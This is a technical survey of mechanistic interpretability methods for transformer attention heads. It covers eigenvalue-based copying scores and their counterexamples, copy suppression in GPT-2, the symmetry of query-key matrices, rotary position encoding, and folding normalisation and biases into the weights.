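Elhage and colleagues computed both scores for the heads of a two-layer model and plotted each head as a point. All the induction heads were in the corner where both scores are highest.

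This evidence could be circular, because they had first noticed these heads by their large key composition with the previous-token head, and one of the two scores comes from the same product of matrices. They answer that a large product need not be positive, and that nothing about the selection favoured positive output-value matrices. This seems right. Flipping the sign of W_OV(1) changes the sign of every eigenvalue of the product but not its Frobenius norm, so choosing heads by norm can't favour either sign.

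The software error behind their composition diagram complicates this slightly. They report that the quantity they computed by mistake responds especially strongly to induction heads, so the selection was less neutral than they intended. But that quantity was also a norm, so the argument about signs still holds.

### A perfect score without copying

Elhage and colleagues warned that a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens lower their own logits. For example, suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and M has rows (-1, -3) and (2, 4). The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and the copying score is 1. But the head promotes B whichever token it attends to. Attending to A lowers A's logit by 1 and raises B's by 2, and attending to B lowers A's logit by 3 and raises B's by 4.

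The eigenvectors are (3, -2) for eigenvalue 1 and (1, -1) for eigenvalue 2. They are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98, so writing A in terms of them takes large coefficients that mostly cancel:

(1, 0) = (3, -2) - 2(1, -1)

M leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, which gives (3, -2) - 4(1, -1) = (-1, 2). A's own logit goes down because the doubled part is subtracted.

The singular values of M are very unequal, about 5.47 and 0.37. M also writes each component at 59 degrees to the direction it reads from, which the eigenvalues don't reveal. A rank-one matrix u v^T is a worse case, because its score is 1 whenever the angle between u and v is even slightly less than 90 degrees. Dividing the trace by the sum of the singular values would catch both cases, since it gives 0.51 for M and the cosine of the angle between u and v for a rank-one matrix.

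A matrix M with positive eigenvalues need not be symmetric or positive definite (x^T M x is positive for every non-zero x). *Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) concludes from positive eigenvalues that the output-value matrix is both. The example has positive eigenvalues, but it is not symmetric, and it is not positive definite because x = (1, 0) gives x^T M x = -1.

A head can also get a perfect copying score while having no direct effect on the prediction. If every entry of its matrix M is 1, the head adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. But M's only non-zero eigenvalue is positive, so the head's copying score is 1.

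### Diagonals and ranks

Elhage and colleagues also considered two tests that skip eigenvalues. We can look at the diagonal of M, which lists each token's effect on its own logit. Or we can count how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. Allowing it to come among the top k avoids penalising a head for promoting the same word with a different capital or an added space. Here is how the tests compare on four matrices with two tokens:

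| Rows of M | Effect of attending to a token | Copying score | Diagonal | Tokens that raise themselves most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), (0, 2) | promotes that token | 1 | 2, 2 | both |
| (-1, -3), (2, 4) | promotes B | 1 | -1, 4 | B only |
| (1, 1), (1, 1) | none after softmax | 1 | 1, 1 | neither (tie) |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | promotes the other token | 0 | 0, 0 | neither |

The trace links the first two tests because it is both the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of the diagonal entries. The copying score is therefore positive exactly when tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues describe such a matrix as "copying on average". The eigenvalues add information beyond the trace only through the score's denominator, which is also the source of the problems in the counterexamples.

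Ranking has the advantage of comparing logits within a column, as softmax does, so adding a constant to the whole column doesn't change the ranks. But it ignores the size of the effect and takes more computation. Swapping the factors doesn't help, because ranking requires computing every entry of M, although this can be done one batch of columns at a time. Elhage and colleagues kept the eigenvalue score as a working definition and said that none of the tests was clearly robust.

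Ranking has been more popular for real language models. Wang and colleagues checked the name movers this way, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) applied a ranking test to heads throughout training. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) required a token to be its own top output in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-2, but accepted the top three in Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more tokens for the same concept. It also passed the embeddings through the first feed-forward layer, except in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where skipping that layer worked better. These adjustments are reasonable, but they make scores hard to compare between models.

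### Negative eigenvalues and copy suppression

A negative eigenvalue of M means that a set of tokens lowers its own logits. Negative eigenvalues of W_OV may be a sign that a head erases information from the residual stream, but negative eigenvalues of M suggest that the head makes the model less likely to repeat a word. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, is a well-studied example.

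*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what head 10.7 does. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. The head then attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which raises the probability of "war".

Their evidence from the weights uses ranks rather than eigenvalues. They replaced W_E in M with the output of the first feed-forward layer for each token, which seems to be what later layers of GPT-2 small use. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream after that layer slightly improved the model's predictions. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the 10 it lowered most. On ordinary web text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, the figure was 78%. The exceptions were largely function words such as "of" and "the". Because the diagonal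 entries are so consistently low, the trace and the copying score are almost certainly negative, but we can't tell from the ranks how close the score is to -1.

The head often suppresses a group of related tokens. In 42% of the cases from web text, the attended token was among the 10 most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In nine tenths of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to the attended one, such as a plural or a capitalised form. Eigenvectors were supposed to pick out these narrow sets of tokens.

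For attention, McDougall and colleagues used the unembedding on the query side because the head is supposed to attend to the token the model is about to predict. In the resulting table, 95.7% of tokens scored higher with themselves than with any other token.

To test how much of the head's behavior this account explains, they kept only the part of each attended token's output that lowers that token's own logit, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The model's output probabilities then shifted 76.9% less than when they replaced the head's direct effect with its average. Measured by the absolute change in prediction error, the reduction was only 45%. The account explains the head's attention less well. When they recomputed attention using only the unembedding directions in the residual stream, they recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after including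 related tokens and fitting a scale and offset for each token.

Copy suppression also partly explains why removing the name movers from the IOI circuit hurts the model much less than expected. Without the name movers copying "Mary", the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and attributed 39% of the resulting compensation to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

McDougall and colleagues don't know why models learn such heads. One theory is that a negative head could cancel a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, as GPT-2 does. In such models, the direct path W_U W_E equals W_E^T W_E, which has no negative eigenvalues, so it tends to predict the current token again. But they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. They suggest that negative heads might instead curb overconfidence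 or correct naive copying by earlier layers.

*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a competing description of heads 10.7 and 11.10, that they favour facts over falsehoods. The prompts state something false, such as that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, and then ask the model to complete the same sentence. Multiplying the attention of these heads by 5 or 10 made GPT-2 give the true answer more often. But the heads also suppressed the true answer when the prompt stated it, as their weights would lead us to expect.

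### Larger and newer models

The eigenvalue score has seen limited use outside toy models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) applies it to a one-layer model with two heads and a vocabulary of eight tokens. The model solves a symbolic version of the IOI task perfectly. One head has only positive eigenvalues in its output-value matrix and promotes both names. The other has two positive eigenvalues and a complex pair with negative real parts, and it mainly writes the difference between the correct name and the wrong one. The two heads' outputs roughly cancel for the wrong name when added together.

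Adhikari also gives the query-key matrices scores of -0.06 and -0.65, and takes the second score to show that the head inhibits attention. I put little weight on that interpretation.

 

The model predicts only at the last token, so in a single layer only that token's row of the query-key table can affect the answer, while the eigenvalues depend on all eight rows.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied whether copying heads in Llama-2-7B matter when the model contradicts the documents it is supposed to answer from. They judged that the eigenvalue test takes too much computation for large models, although swapping the factors reduces it to a 128 by 128 matrix per head. They instead ranked heads partly by the trace of M and partly by Gershgorin discs, which are circles around the diagonal entries that must contain the eigenvalues. The radius of each disc is the sum of the absolute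 values of all other entries in its row, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 the discs are probably too wide to show much about where the eigenvalues are.

A more serious problem is that the ranking uses the absolute value of the trace, so a strong copy-suppressing head counts as a copying head. The score correlated at 0.41 with how much a head's use of the documents differed between truthful and false answers, but the way the score is calculated means this correlation can't be attributed to copying alone.

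*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) measures copying by running the model. It feeds Gemma, Llama and Qwen models sequences of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and measures how much each head adds to the logit of the right token in the second half. It multiplies this by a measure of whether the head attends to the right place. In Gemma, the 20 heads with the highest products included 7 of the 20 that mattered most for reading out arithmetic answers. In Qwen, they included only 2, which is close to chance. So a head can be good at copying without being important for a task that seems to require copying.

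*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates copying tokens from copying concepts by patching the outputs of heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The heads' scores for the two kinds of copying were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in the fourth, so a single number is unlikely to measure both.

Some studies still use the weights but look at particular entries. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) computes the entry of M that links the source token to the target token in each example. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) measures the strength of the diagonal of W_QK(2) W_OV(1), a version of the induction test without the embeddings. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) checks whether heads in Pythia write towards the name they attend to, but bases its causal claim on replacing the value at the source position. It cautions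 that a head's output can decode as copying even if the decoded direction doesn't drive the behaviour.

In the most recent test of this style of analysis, *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level transformers, without their embeddings, and asked which heads copy. Claude could compute anything from the weights but could not run the networks. In all 15 runs, without being prompted to, it formed the query-key and output-value products and examined their spectra, along with composition scores.

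In every run, Claude named the one head per model that Kundu had independently measured to be an induction head. Every head it named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. But in two of the three models it also named heads with scores of only 0.03 to 0.19, compared with 0.52 and 0.57 for the real induction heads. It never found the strongest previous-token head in the model trained on Python code, because it assumed such heads must be in the first layer.

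## What does the query-key matrix say about which tokens attend to which?

To test for copying, we check whether a single vector comes out of W_OV pointing in the direction it went in. A score from W_QK depends on two vectors, so we can also check how it changes when they are swapped. A head might score "dog" attending to "cat" as highly as "cat" attending to "dog", or it might score only one of them highly. We can separate these cases by splitting W_QK into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part.

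### The two parts of a score

Write M for W_QK. Any square matrix is the sum of S = (M + M^T)/2, which equals its own transpose, and A = (M - M^T)/2, which equals minus its transpose. For any vector x, the number x^T A x equals its transpose x^T A^T x, which is -x^T A x. Only zero equals its own negative, so A adds nothing to the score of a vector with itself. For two vectors, the same step gives

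score(i, i) = x_i^T S x_i

score(i, j) + score(j, i) = 2 x_i^T S x_j

score(i, j) - score(j, i) = 2 x_i^T A x_j

S therefore determines the average of the two scores, and A determines the difference between them. *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer* (2026) also shows that the two scores are equal for every possible input only if A is zero. The squared Frobenius norms of S and A add up to that of M, so we can measure what share of a head is symmetric.

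Equal scores don't imply equal attention, because softmax compares each score with the others in its own row. In a GPT-style model, where tokens can't attend to later tokens, only one of score(i, j) and score(j, i) is used in any given text. The other is the score the model would use if the two vectors swapped places.

### A head that attends one way

Let token 1 be (1, 0) and token 2 be (0, 1), and let M have rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The score is 1 when token 1 is the query and token 2 is the key, and zero for the other three query-key pairs. The head is selective even though both eigenvalues of M are zero.

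The SVD of M shows which token attends to which. It has one nonzero component, with singular value 1, u = (1, 0) for the attending position and v = (0, 1) for the attended one. The transpose of M, which describes a head in which token 2 attends to token 1, has the same eigenvalues and singular values, but u and v are swapped, which shows that the direction of attention is reversed.

S has rows (0, 1/2) and (1/2, 0), with eigenvalue 1/2 for (1, 1) and -1/2 for (1, -1). A has rows (0, 1/2) and (-1/2, 0), so adding it to S raises one of the two scores from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the other from 1/2 to 0. The nonzero singular values of an antisymmetric matrix come in equal pairs. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) splits the table of scores for a particular text in the same way and describes each pair as a source pattern and a sink pattern.

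The discussion below uses two summary numbers. The symmetry score is (‖S‖² - ‖A‖²)/‖M‖² in Frobenius norms, which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of M divided by the sum of its squared singular values. The average cosine is the mean of the cosines between u_k and v_k, weighted by the singular values. It equals the trace of M divided by the sum of the singular values, the same ratio that would have identified the false positives in the copying test.

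| Rows of M | What the head does | Eigenvalues of M | Eigenvalues of S | Symmetry score | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1 attends to 2 | 0, 0 | 1/2, -1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | each attends to the other | 1, -1 | 1, -1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1), (-1, 0) | 1 attends to 2, 2 avoids 1 | i, -i | 0, 0 | -1 | 0 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | each attends to itself | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
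| (-1, 0), (0, -1) | each avoids itself | -1, -1 | -1, -1 | 1 | -1 |

A symmetry score of zero is easy to misread. The perfectly one-way head gets it, and so, very nearly, does a large random matrix.

### Similar and opposite vectors

Let p_k be orthogonal unit eigenvectors of S and λ_k their eigenvalues. The symmetric part of a score is then

x_i^T S x_j = Σ_k λ_k (p_k · x_i)(p_k · x_j)

A positive eigenvalue raises the score between two vectors whose components along p_k have the same sign, so similar vectors attend to each other. A negative eigenvalue makes vectors with opposite signs along p_k attend to each other, and it lowers each vector's score with itself. Kühn's *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics* studies an idealised model in which one symmetric matrix serves as both W_QK and the value matrix. If one positive eigenvalue dominates all the others in magnitude,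 repeated attention aligns all the tokens along its eigenvector. In the other regime, the tokens split into two groups at opposite ends of the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue.

Head 1.5 in GPT-2 small seems to use both signs. According to *The self hating attention head*, an Alignment Forum post, "cat" attends to "dog" and "horse" and "red" attends to "blue", but tokens do not attend to themselves or their own variant spellings. If no related token is present, the head attends to the start of the text. Replacing the position embeddings or the first attention layer's output with their average made almost no difference, so the head's input is essentially each token's embedding plus the output of the first feed-forward layer.

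One symmetric matrix can do this. Suppose each animal's vector is the sum of a unit vector shared by all animals and a unit vector of its own, colours are built the same way, and all these unit vectors are orthogonal. If the shared directions have eigenvalue 3 and the individual ones have eigenvalue -2, "dog" scores 3 with "cat", 3 - 2 = 1 with itself, and 0 with "red". In the real head, scores peak for pairs of vectors with a cosine of about 0.95, and S alone reproduces the whole pattern.

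The post's main structural evidence, that 33 of 64 eigenvalues of S are negative, means very little. A vector's score with itself is q · k = (‖q + k‖² - ‖q - k‖²)/4, which is a sum of 64 squares minus another sum of 64 squares. As long as the rows of W_Q and W_K are linearly independent, S therefore has exactly 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, in this head and in every other head of the same size. The one-way head above has one of each, though it doesn't suppress anything. More generally, a single component of strength σ whose two directions have cosine c gives S the eigenvalues σ(c ± 1)/2. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) finds that in trained heads, the positive eigenvalues are also roughly proportional to the absolute values of the negative ones when each set is listed in decreasing order.

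The post also scaled the negative eigenvalues by 1.1, 0 and -0.5 and recomputed the scores. Each token's attention to itself grew as the factor fell. This follows from the algebra, since each negative eigenvalue can only lower a token's score with itself. But attention within categories survived, which suggests that the grouping and the self-avoidance use different directions.

### What training does to symmetry

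In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) trace symmetry in attention heads to the training objective. Encoder-only models such as BERT learn to fill in hidden tokens using the rest of the text, while decoder-only models such as GPT learn to predict each token from the ones before it.

Their derivation starts from the fact that the score x_i^T M x_j changes with M at the rate x_i x_j^T. Leaving softmax aside, a training step thus adds to M a sum of rank-one terms β_ij x_i x_j^T, where the number β_ij reflects how attention from i to j affects the error in predicting token i. (Real training updates W_Q and W_K separately. This multiplies each term by a further matrix on one side or the other, and the theory treats the difference as harmless.)

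An encoder can use j to predict i and i to predict j, so both terms occur. Writing S_ij and A_ij for the two parts of x_i x_j^T, they add up to

(β_ij + β_ji) S_ij + (β_ij - β_ji) A_ij

Saponati and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the two tokens are about equally useful for predicting each other. If they are, the antisymmetric part cancels. The cancellation also requires both tokens to be prediction targets, and encoders usually hide only 15% to 30% of a text. Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric.

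In a decoder, one of the two terms is always missing, so nothing cancels. Saponati and colleagues also argue that decoders develop a few columns of M with very large norms. Column k multiplies coordinate k of the attended vector, so if the column is large, that coordinate can strongly affect the score whatever the query.

1. When one token serves as context for many others, its update is a sum of their vectors times x^T, where x is the context token's own vector.
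2. Suppose the predicted tokens' vectors vary more along some coordinates than others, while x varies equally along all of them. Then the expected squared norm of a column exceeds that of any row whose coordinate varies less than average.
3. When many tokens serve to predict one, the argument runs in reverse and rows grow faster.

The theory is much less convincing about column dominance than about symmetry. Columns dominate rows only if tokens act as context more than as targets, but every pair has one context token and one target, so the totals are equal. Saponati and colleagues assume that most tokens in the vocabulary act more often as context, as words that tend to come early in a text would. They concede that without correlations between tokens, the two objectives would not differ in this respect.

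They then measured dozens of pretrained models. Their printed formula for the symmetry score has an extra factor of 2 that doesn't fit the range they give for it, from -1 to 1. Their directionality score compares the total norm of unusually large rows with that of unusually large columns, and -1 means that only columns stand out. These are medians across layers:

| Model | Type | Symmetry | Directionality |
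|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder | 0.77 | -0.79 |
| BERT-base | encoder | 0.51 | -0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.47 | -0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | encoder | 0.18 | -0.04 |
| GPT-2 | decoder | 0.15 | -0.58 |
| Llama 2 13B | decoder | 0.17 | -0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | decoder | 0.00 | -0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | decoder | 0.03 | -0.17 |

Symmetry scores separate encoders from decoders almost perfectly. Across the full list, encoders range from 0.18 to 0.77 and decoders from 0.00 to 0.19. Directionality scores do not separate them as well. BERT-tiny, an encoder, has the most extreme score of any model, and Llama 3 8B is listed twice, at -0.65 and 0.01, without explanation.

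More seriously, the directionality score depends on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the stream changes the row and column norms but does not change the symmetry score. The name is also misleading. If a head's query-key matrix is antisymmetric, swapping two tokens reverses the sign of their score, yet the head's directionality is zero because row k and column k have equal norms.

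These numbers describe whole layers, not single heads. Saponati and colleagues multiply a layer's full query and key matrices, which adds up the W_QK of all its heads. The model never computes this sum, because each head applies its own softmax. The decoders with scores closest to zero, including Llama 3 and Mistral, share keys between heads, which may partly explain their low scores. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* measured heads separately and found that between 76% and 99% of them, depending on the model, were more symmetric than a random product of matrices. Exceeding that baseline doesn't take much symmetry, because it is barely above an even split, but the result suggests that the layer-wide sum hides some symmetry. Some heads were almost entirely symmetric.

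Saponati and colleagues got better evidence for the role of the objective by training the same 12-layer architecture as an encoder and separately as a decoder, on Wikipedia, on web text and on a set of online comments. The encoders were more symmetric on all three datasets. The decoders had larger columns, though the gap was smaller on the web text and the comments. In pretrained models that have both an encoder and a decoder, such as T5, the encoder half was more symmetric, but directionality barely differed.

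### Starting from a symmetric matrix

If encoders drift towards symmetry during training, starting with a symmetric query-key matrix might save time. Saponati and colleagues set W_K equal to W_Q at the start of training and then let them change freely.

| Training text | Layers | Final loss, random start | Final loss, symmetric start | Training saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 4 | 2.782 | 2.758 | 26% |
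| Wikipedia | 4 | 0.984 | 0.812 | 73% |
| Web text | 4 | 1.106 | 0.907 | 69% |
| Comments | 12 | 1.419 | 1.430 | 0% |
| Wikipedia | 12 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 20% |
| Web text | 12 | 0.297 | 0.274 | 35% |

The last column shows how much sooner the model reached the final loss of its randomly initialised counterpart. The gains are much smaller at 12 layers than at 4, and Saponati and colleagues leave open whether large models would also benefit. The matrices lost some of their symmetry during training but ended more symmetric than randomly initialised ones.

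It isn't clear that symmetry causes the improvement. Setting W_K = W_Q makes M equal to W_Q^T W_Q, which has no negative eigenvalues, so at the start of training each token also favours vectors like its own. The same is true of an earlier method that starts W_QK near the identity matrix to improve image classification, which Saponati and colleagues cite as a special case of theirs. Starting with a symmetric matrix that has eigenvalues of both signs would distinguish the two explanations. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) points out that if W_K and W_Q were kept equal throughout training, rather than only at the start, no token could have a negative score with itself, and no pair of tokens could have different scores in the two directions.

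### Similar and different patches in images

In a vision transformer, the tokens are image patches, and each patch can attend to every other. Many researchers assumed that patches mainly attend to similar patches, which would group the parts of an object together. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on 16 models in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, first by observing the attention and then by examining the weights.

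The first test used 2,001 pictures that each show a group of similar objects and one odd one out. For one patch on the odd object and one on the group, it measured how much of the patch's attention fell on objects of its own kind, on the other kind and on the background. In most models, patches attended mostly to their own kind in early layers, then shifted towards the background and the other kind. One exception was SimMIM, which learns by reconstructing hidden pixels. Its later layers attended more to the same kind, but this trend disappeared after further training to classify images.

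To analyze the weights, Pan and colleagues took the SVD of each W_QK and computed the average cosine. A high value means the head makes a patch attend to features it already contains. The cosines were high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, in some models to zero by the middle layers. They rose again near the end in several models, including SimMIM before the extra training, the self-supervised DINO models, the DeiT models, which learn from a teacher model, and the largest standard models. Pan and colleagues suggest that the training objective affects the last layers most. Reconstructing a hidden patch requires consistency with similar patches, while classification requires evidence from across the scene. Their SimMIM comparison supports this, since the same model's pattern changed when its objective did.

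Saponati and colleagues found that the late layers of their encoders were the most symmetric, which seems to conflict with this result. The training objective may explain some of the difference, as those encoders also learned to fill gaps. But the symmetry score and the average cosine can also give conflicting results for the same head. If two tokens attend to each other and not to themselves, as in the second row of the table of small matrices, the symmetry score is 1 and the average cosine is 0.

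A low cosine doesn't prove that patches attend to different patches, either. In the one-way head, the vector (1, 1), which contains both directions, has a score of 1 with itself. Pan and colleagues also left out the biases because these don't depend on the input, but the query bias multiplies every key and so can raise the scores of some patches whatever the query. The attention measurements avoid both problems, and their agreement with the cosines is the best reason to trust the overall trend.

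Many individual components were also interpretable. Some linked parts of the same object, and others linked an object to its background. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, cite this as one of several findings that singular vectors match features, and ask why they should match. "Similar" is still ambiguous, because two patches can be alike in content or merely close together. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore splits each patch's vector into a positional part and a content part before taking the SVD, to show whether each pair of directions reflects position, content or both.

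## How do rotary positions, normalisation and shared keys change the matrices?

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so one query-key matrix per head covers both position and content. Most recent open-weight language models, including Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3, instead rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. Their heads also share keys and values in various ways, and some models normalise queries and keys. These changes affect W_QK much more than W_OV.

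### One matrix per distance

Rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits the d_head coordinates of a query or key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position m, it turns the kth plane by an angle mθ_k. The matrix R_m that does this is zero except for 2 by 2 blocks along its diagonal, and the kth block has rows (cos mθ_k, -sin mθ_k) and (sin mθ_k, cos mθ_k). Turning back by m steps and forward by n steps is the same as turning by n - m steps, so

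score(m, n) = (R_m W_Q x_m)^T (R_n W_K x_n) = x_m^T W_Q^T R_(n-m) W_K x_n

In the standard version, θ_k = 10,000^(-2(k-1)/d_head). The fastest plane turns by 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a circle in just over six tokens. The slowest takes more than 50,000 tokens. Llama 3 slows most planes down by replacing 10,000 with 500,000.

The head now has a different query-key matrix for each distance r = n - m. Let W_Q,k and W_K,k be the kth pairs of rows of W_Q and W_K, and let J be a quarter turn. Then

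W_QK(r) = Σ_k [cos(rθ_k) W_Q,k^T W_K,k + sin(rθ_k) W_Q,k^T J W_K,k]

If W_Q and W_K have full rank, the query side and the key side each read the same d_head-dimensional subspace at every distance. The rotation changes which directions in one subspace match which directions in the other, so eigenvalues, singular values and symmetry generally depend on the distance r. For example, if W_Q and W_K are both the identity on a single plane with θ = 1, the head favours similar vectors at distance zero. At a distance of three tokens, it favours opposite vectors, because cos 3 ≈ -0.99.

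In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found heads in Gemma 7B that use the rotation to attend by position alone. In the first layer, head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. The researchers also proved that a head without position encoding can't do either, because it can't tell repeated tokens apart.

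Their construction for a previous-token head gives every token the same key and makes every query equal to that key rotated back by one step. Each plane's contribution is then proportional to cos((r + 1)θ_k), which peaks at r = -1. In the fastest plane, the cosine is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. But it rises again to 0.96 for the token seven positions back, so the head needs several planes to single out the previous token.

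### Fewer free changes of basis

Without rotary encoding, we could replace W_Q with A W_Q and W_K with A^-T W_K for any invertible A, and the attention scores would stay the same. With rotary encoding, this only works if A^T R_r A^-T equals R_r, the rotation for distance r, so A has to commute with R_r for every distance. A can't mix planes that turn at different speeds, and within a plane it can only rotate and rescale. Each 2×2 block of A therefore has rows (a, -b) and (b, a). With d_head = 128, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384.

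Tran and colleagues proved that these are the only free changes of basis for queries and keys, under conditions much like those for models without rotary encoding. The freedom between W_V and W_O is unchanged because no rotation separates them. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights at lower precision, uses only the freedom between W_V and W_O. It applies rotations without rescaling, which leaves queries and keys with one free angle per plane, too little to help.

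Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that 1/(2H) of the weights in a standard attention layer with H heads are redundant, which is about 4% for GPT-2 small. Rotary encoding removes nearly half of that redundancy, but it doesn't make the coordinates inside a head meaningful. We can still rescale each rotary plane by a different factor, so, as Yao and colleagues point out, angles between keys aren't properties of the model's function.

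### Choosing what to decompose

The simplest approach is to leave out the rotation and analyse W_Q^T W_K, as Saponati and colleagues did when they measured symmetry in Llama and Mistral. This is the matrix for distance zero, so it is exact only when a token attends to itself, and in that case its antisymmetric part has no effect. It is still a good approximation for slow planes at short distances, but it would not show that the head described above attends to the previous token. Franco and colleagues also used distance zero in a toy model with rotary encoding, and the singular vectors still lined up with features.

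Choosing another distance helps only if the head always works at that distance. An induction head, for example, has to find an earlier token wherever it occurs. Averaging W_QK(r) over many distances avoids having to choose, but it nearly eliminates the fast planes, which positional heads rely on most. Over 1,000 consecutive distances, the average keeps at most about 0.2% of the fastest plane's contribution and nearly all of the slowest plane's.

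Analysing each plane separately loses nothing in principle. Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of queries and keys in each plane of Gemma 7B, using ten Shakespeare quotations. The product of the query and key lengths limits how much a plane can add to a score. The remaining changes of basis can alter the individual lengths but not their product. Queries and keys were much longer in the slow planes, while the positional heads relied on the fastest ones.

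The drawback is that we no longer get one ranked list of components. Different planes can read overlapping directions in the residual stream, and a single behaviour can involve several planes. In one Gemma head, a token attends to the previous token if that is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start of the text. The head uses fast planes to find the previous token, and Barbero and colleagues think it uses a slow band to attend to the start.

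They also suspect that slow planes mainly carry meaning, because rotation barely affects them over short distances, though even these planes drift out of alignment over a long enough text. To test this, they trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with no rotation in the slowest quarter of planes. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on Wikipedia and was almost unchanged on a second dataset. This is weak evidence that slow planes mainly carry meaning, but such a model would be easier to analyse because the unrotated coordinates use the same query-key matrix at every distance.

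Another option is to move the rotation into the token vectors. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, replace x_m with W_Q^+ R_m W_Q x_m, where W_Q^+ is the pseudo-inverse of W_Q, and do the same on the key side with W_K. The fixed matrix W_Q^T W_K then gives the exact scores, so each head needs only one SVD, whereas an earlier version of their method used a separate matrix for each distance. The new version requires W_Q and W_K to have full rank and not be too close to rank-deficient, which they confirmed for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

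However, the contributions of singular components can depend on absolute position. If we move a pair of token vectors along the text without changing the distance between them, their score stays the same, but the rotation can shift part of that score from one component to another. A singular vector of the fixed matrix also corresponds to different directions in the original stream at different positions.

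### Folding layer normalisation into the weights

Before a head reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix P that deletes one direction, as the code comments in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py* (2026) explain. If D is the diagonal matrix of learned weights and b is the learned bias, then

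W_Q (D P x / s + b) = (W_Q D P) x / s + W_Q b

So W_Q D P replaces W_Q, and W_Q b becomes part of the query bias. The same substitution works for keys and values. *further comments*, a set of notes on TransformerLens, argues that it never makes sense to treat the normalisation weights and the next matrix as separate objects. Llama and most newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and has no bias, so only D needs to be folded into the weight matrices.

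Folding can change the conclusions we draw from the eigenvalues. W_QK becomes P D W_QK D P, which is still symmetric if W_QK was. But W_OV becomes W_OV D P, with D on only one side. For example, suppose W_OV is diagonal with entries 1 and -0.5, which gives a copying score of 1/3. If we ignore P, folding in learned weights of 1 and 4 changes the entries to 1 and -2, and the score to -1/3.

The division by s can't be folded into the weights because s depends on the input. Each attention score contains the factor 1/(s_m s_n). The query's scale s_m is the same for every source token, so it only makes the attention sharper or flatter. The source token's scale s_n can change which token receives the most attention. We can freeze these scales for a particular text, but we can't compute them from the weights alone.

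### Biases need one more dimension

To include biases, we add an entry that always equals 1 to the normalised input vector, and add b_Q and b_K as extra columns of W_Q and W_K. In GPT-2 small, the query-key matrix grows to 769 by 769:

| | Source vector | Source constant |
|---|---|---|
| Query vector | W_Q^T W_K | W_Q^T b_K |
| Query constant | b_Q^T W_K | b_Q^T b_K |

Its rank is still at most 64. The right-hand column adds the same amount to the score of every source token, so softmax cancels it and the key bias has no effect on attention. (Morrow also shows that some bias terms can't affect the output.) But the column does affect the SVD, so it's best to set b_K to zero before computing it. Franco, Rohr and colleagues avoid the extra dimension by adding W_Q^+ b_Q to the query token's vector and W_K^+ b_K to the source token's.

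With rotary encoding, the key bias does matter, because the bottom-right term becomes b_Q^T R_r b_K. This term gives some distances higher scores than others, regardless of the tokens. With or without rotary encoding, the value bias adds the constant W_O b_V to the output, because attention weights sum to 1.

### Normalised queries and keys

Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 also normalise the queries and keys themselves, which helps keep training stable. Leaving out learned weights, rotation and constant factors, the score becomes

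score(m, n) = x_m^T W_Q^T W_K x_n / (‖W_Q x_m‖ ‖W_K x_n‖)

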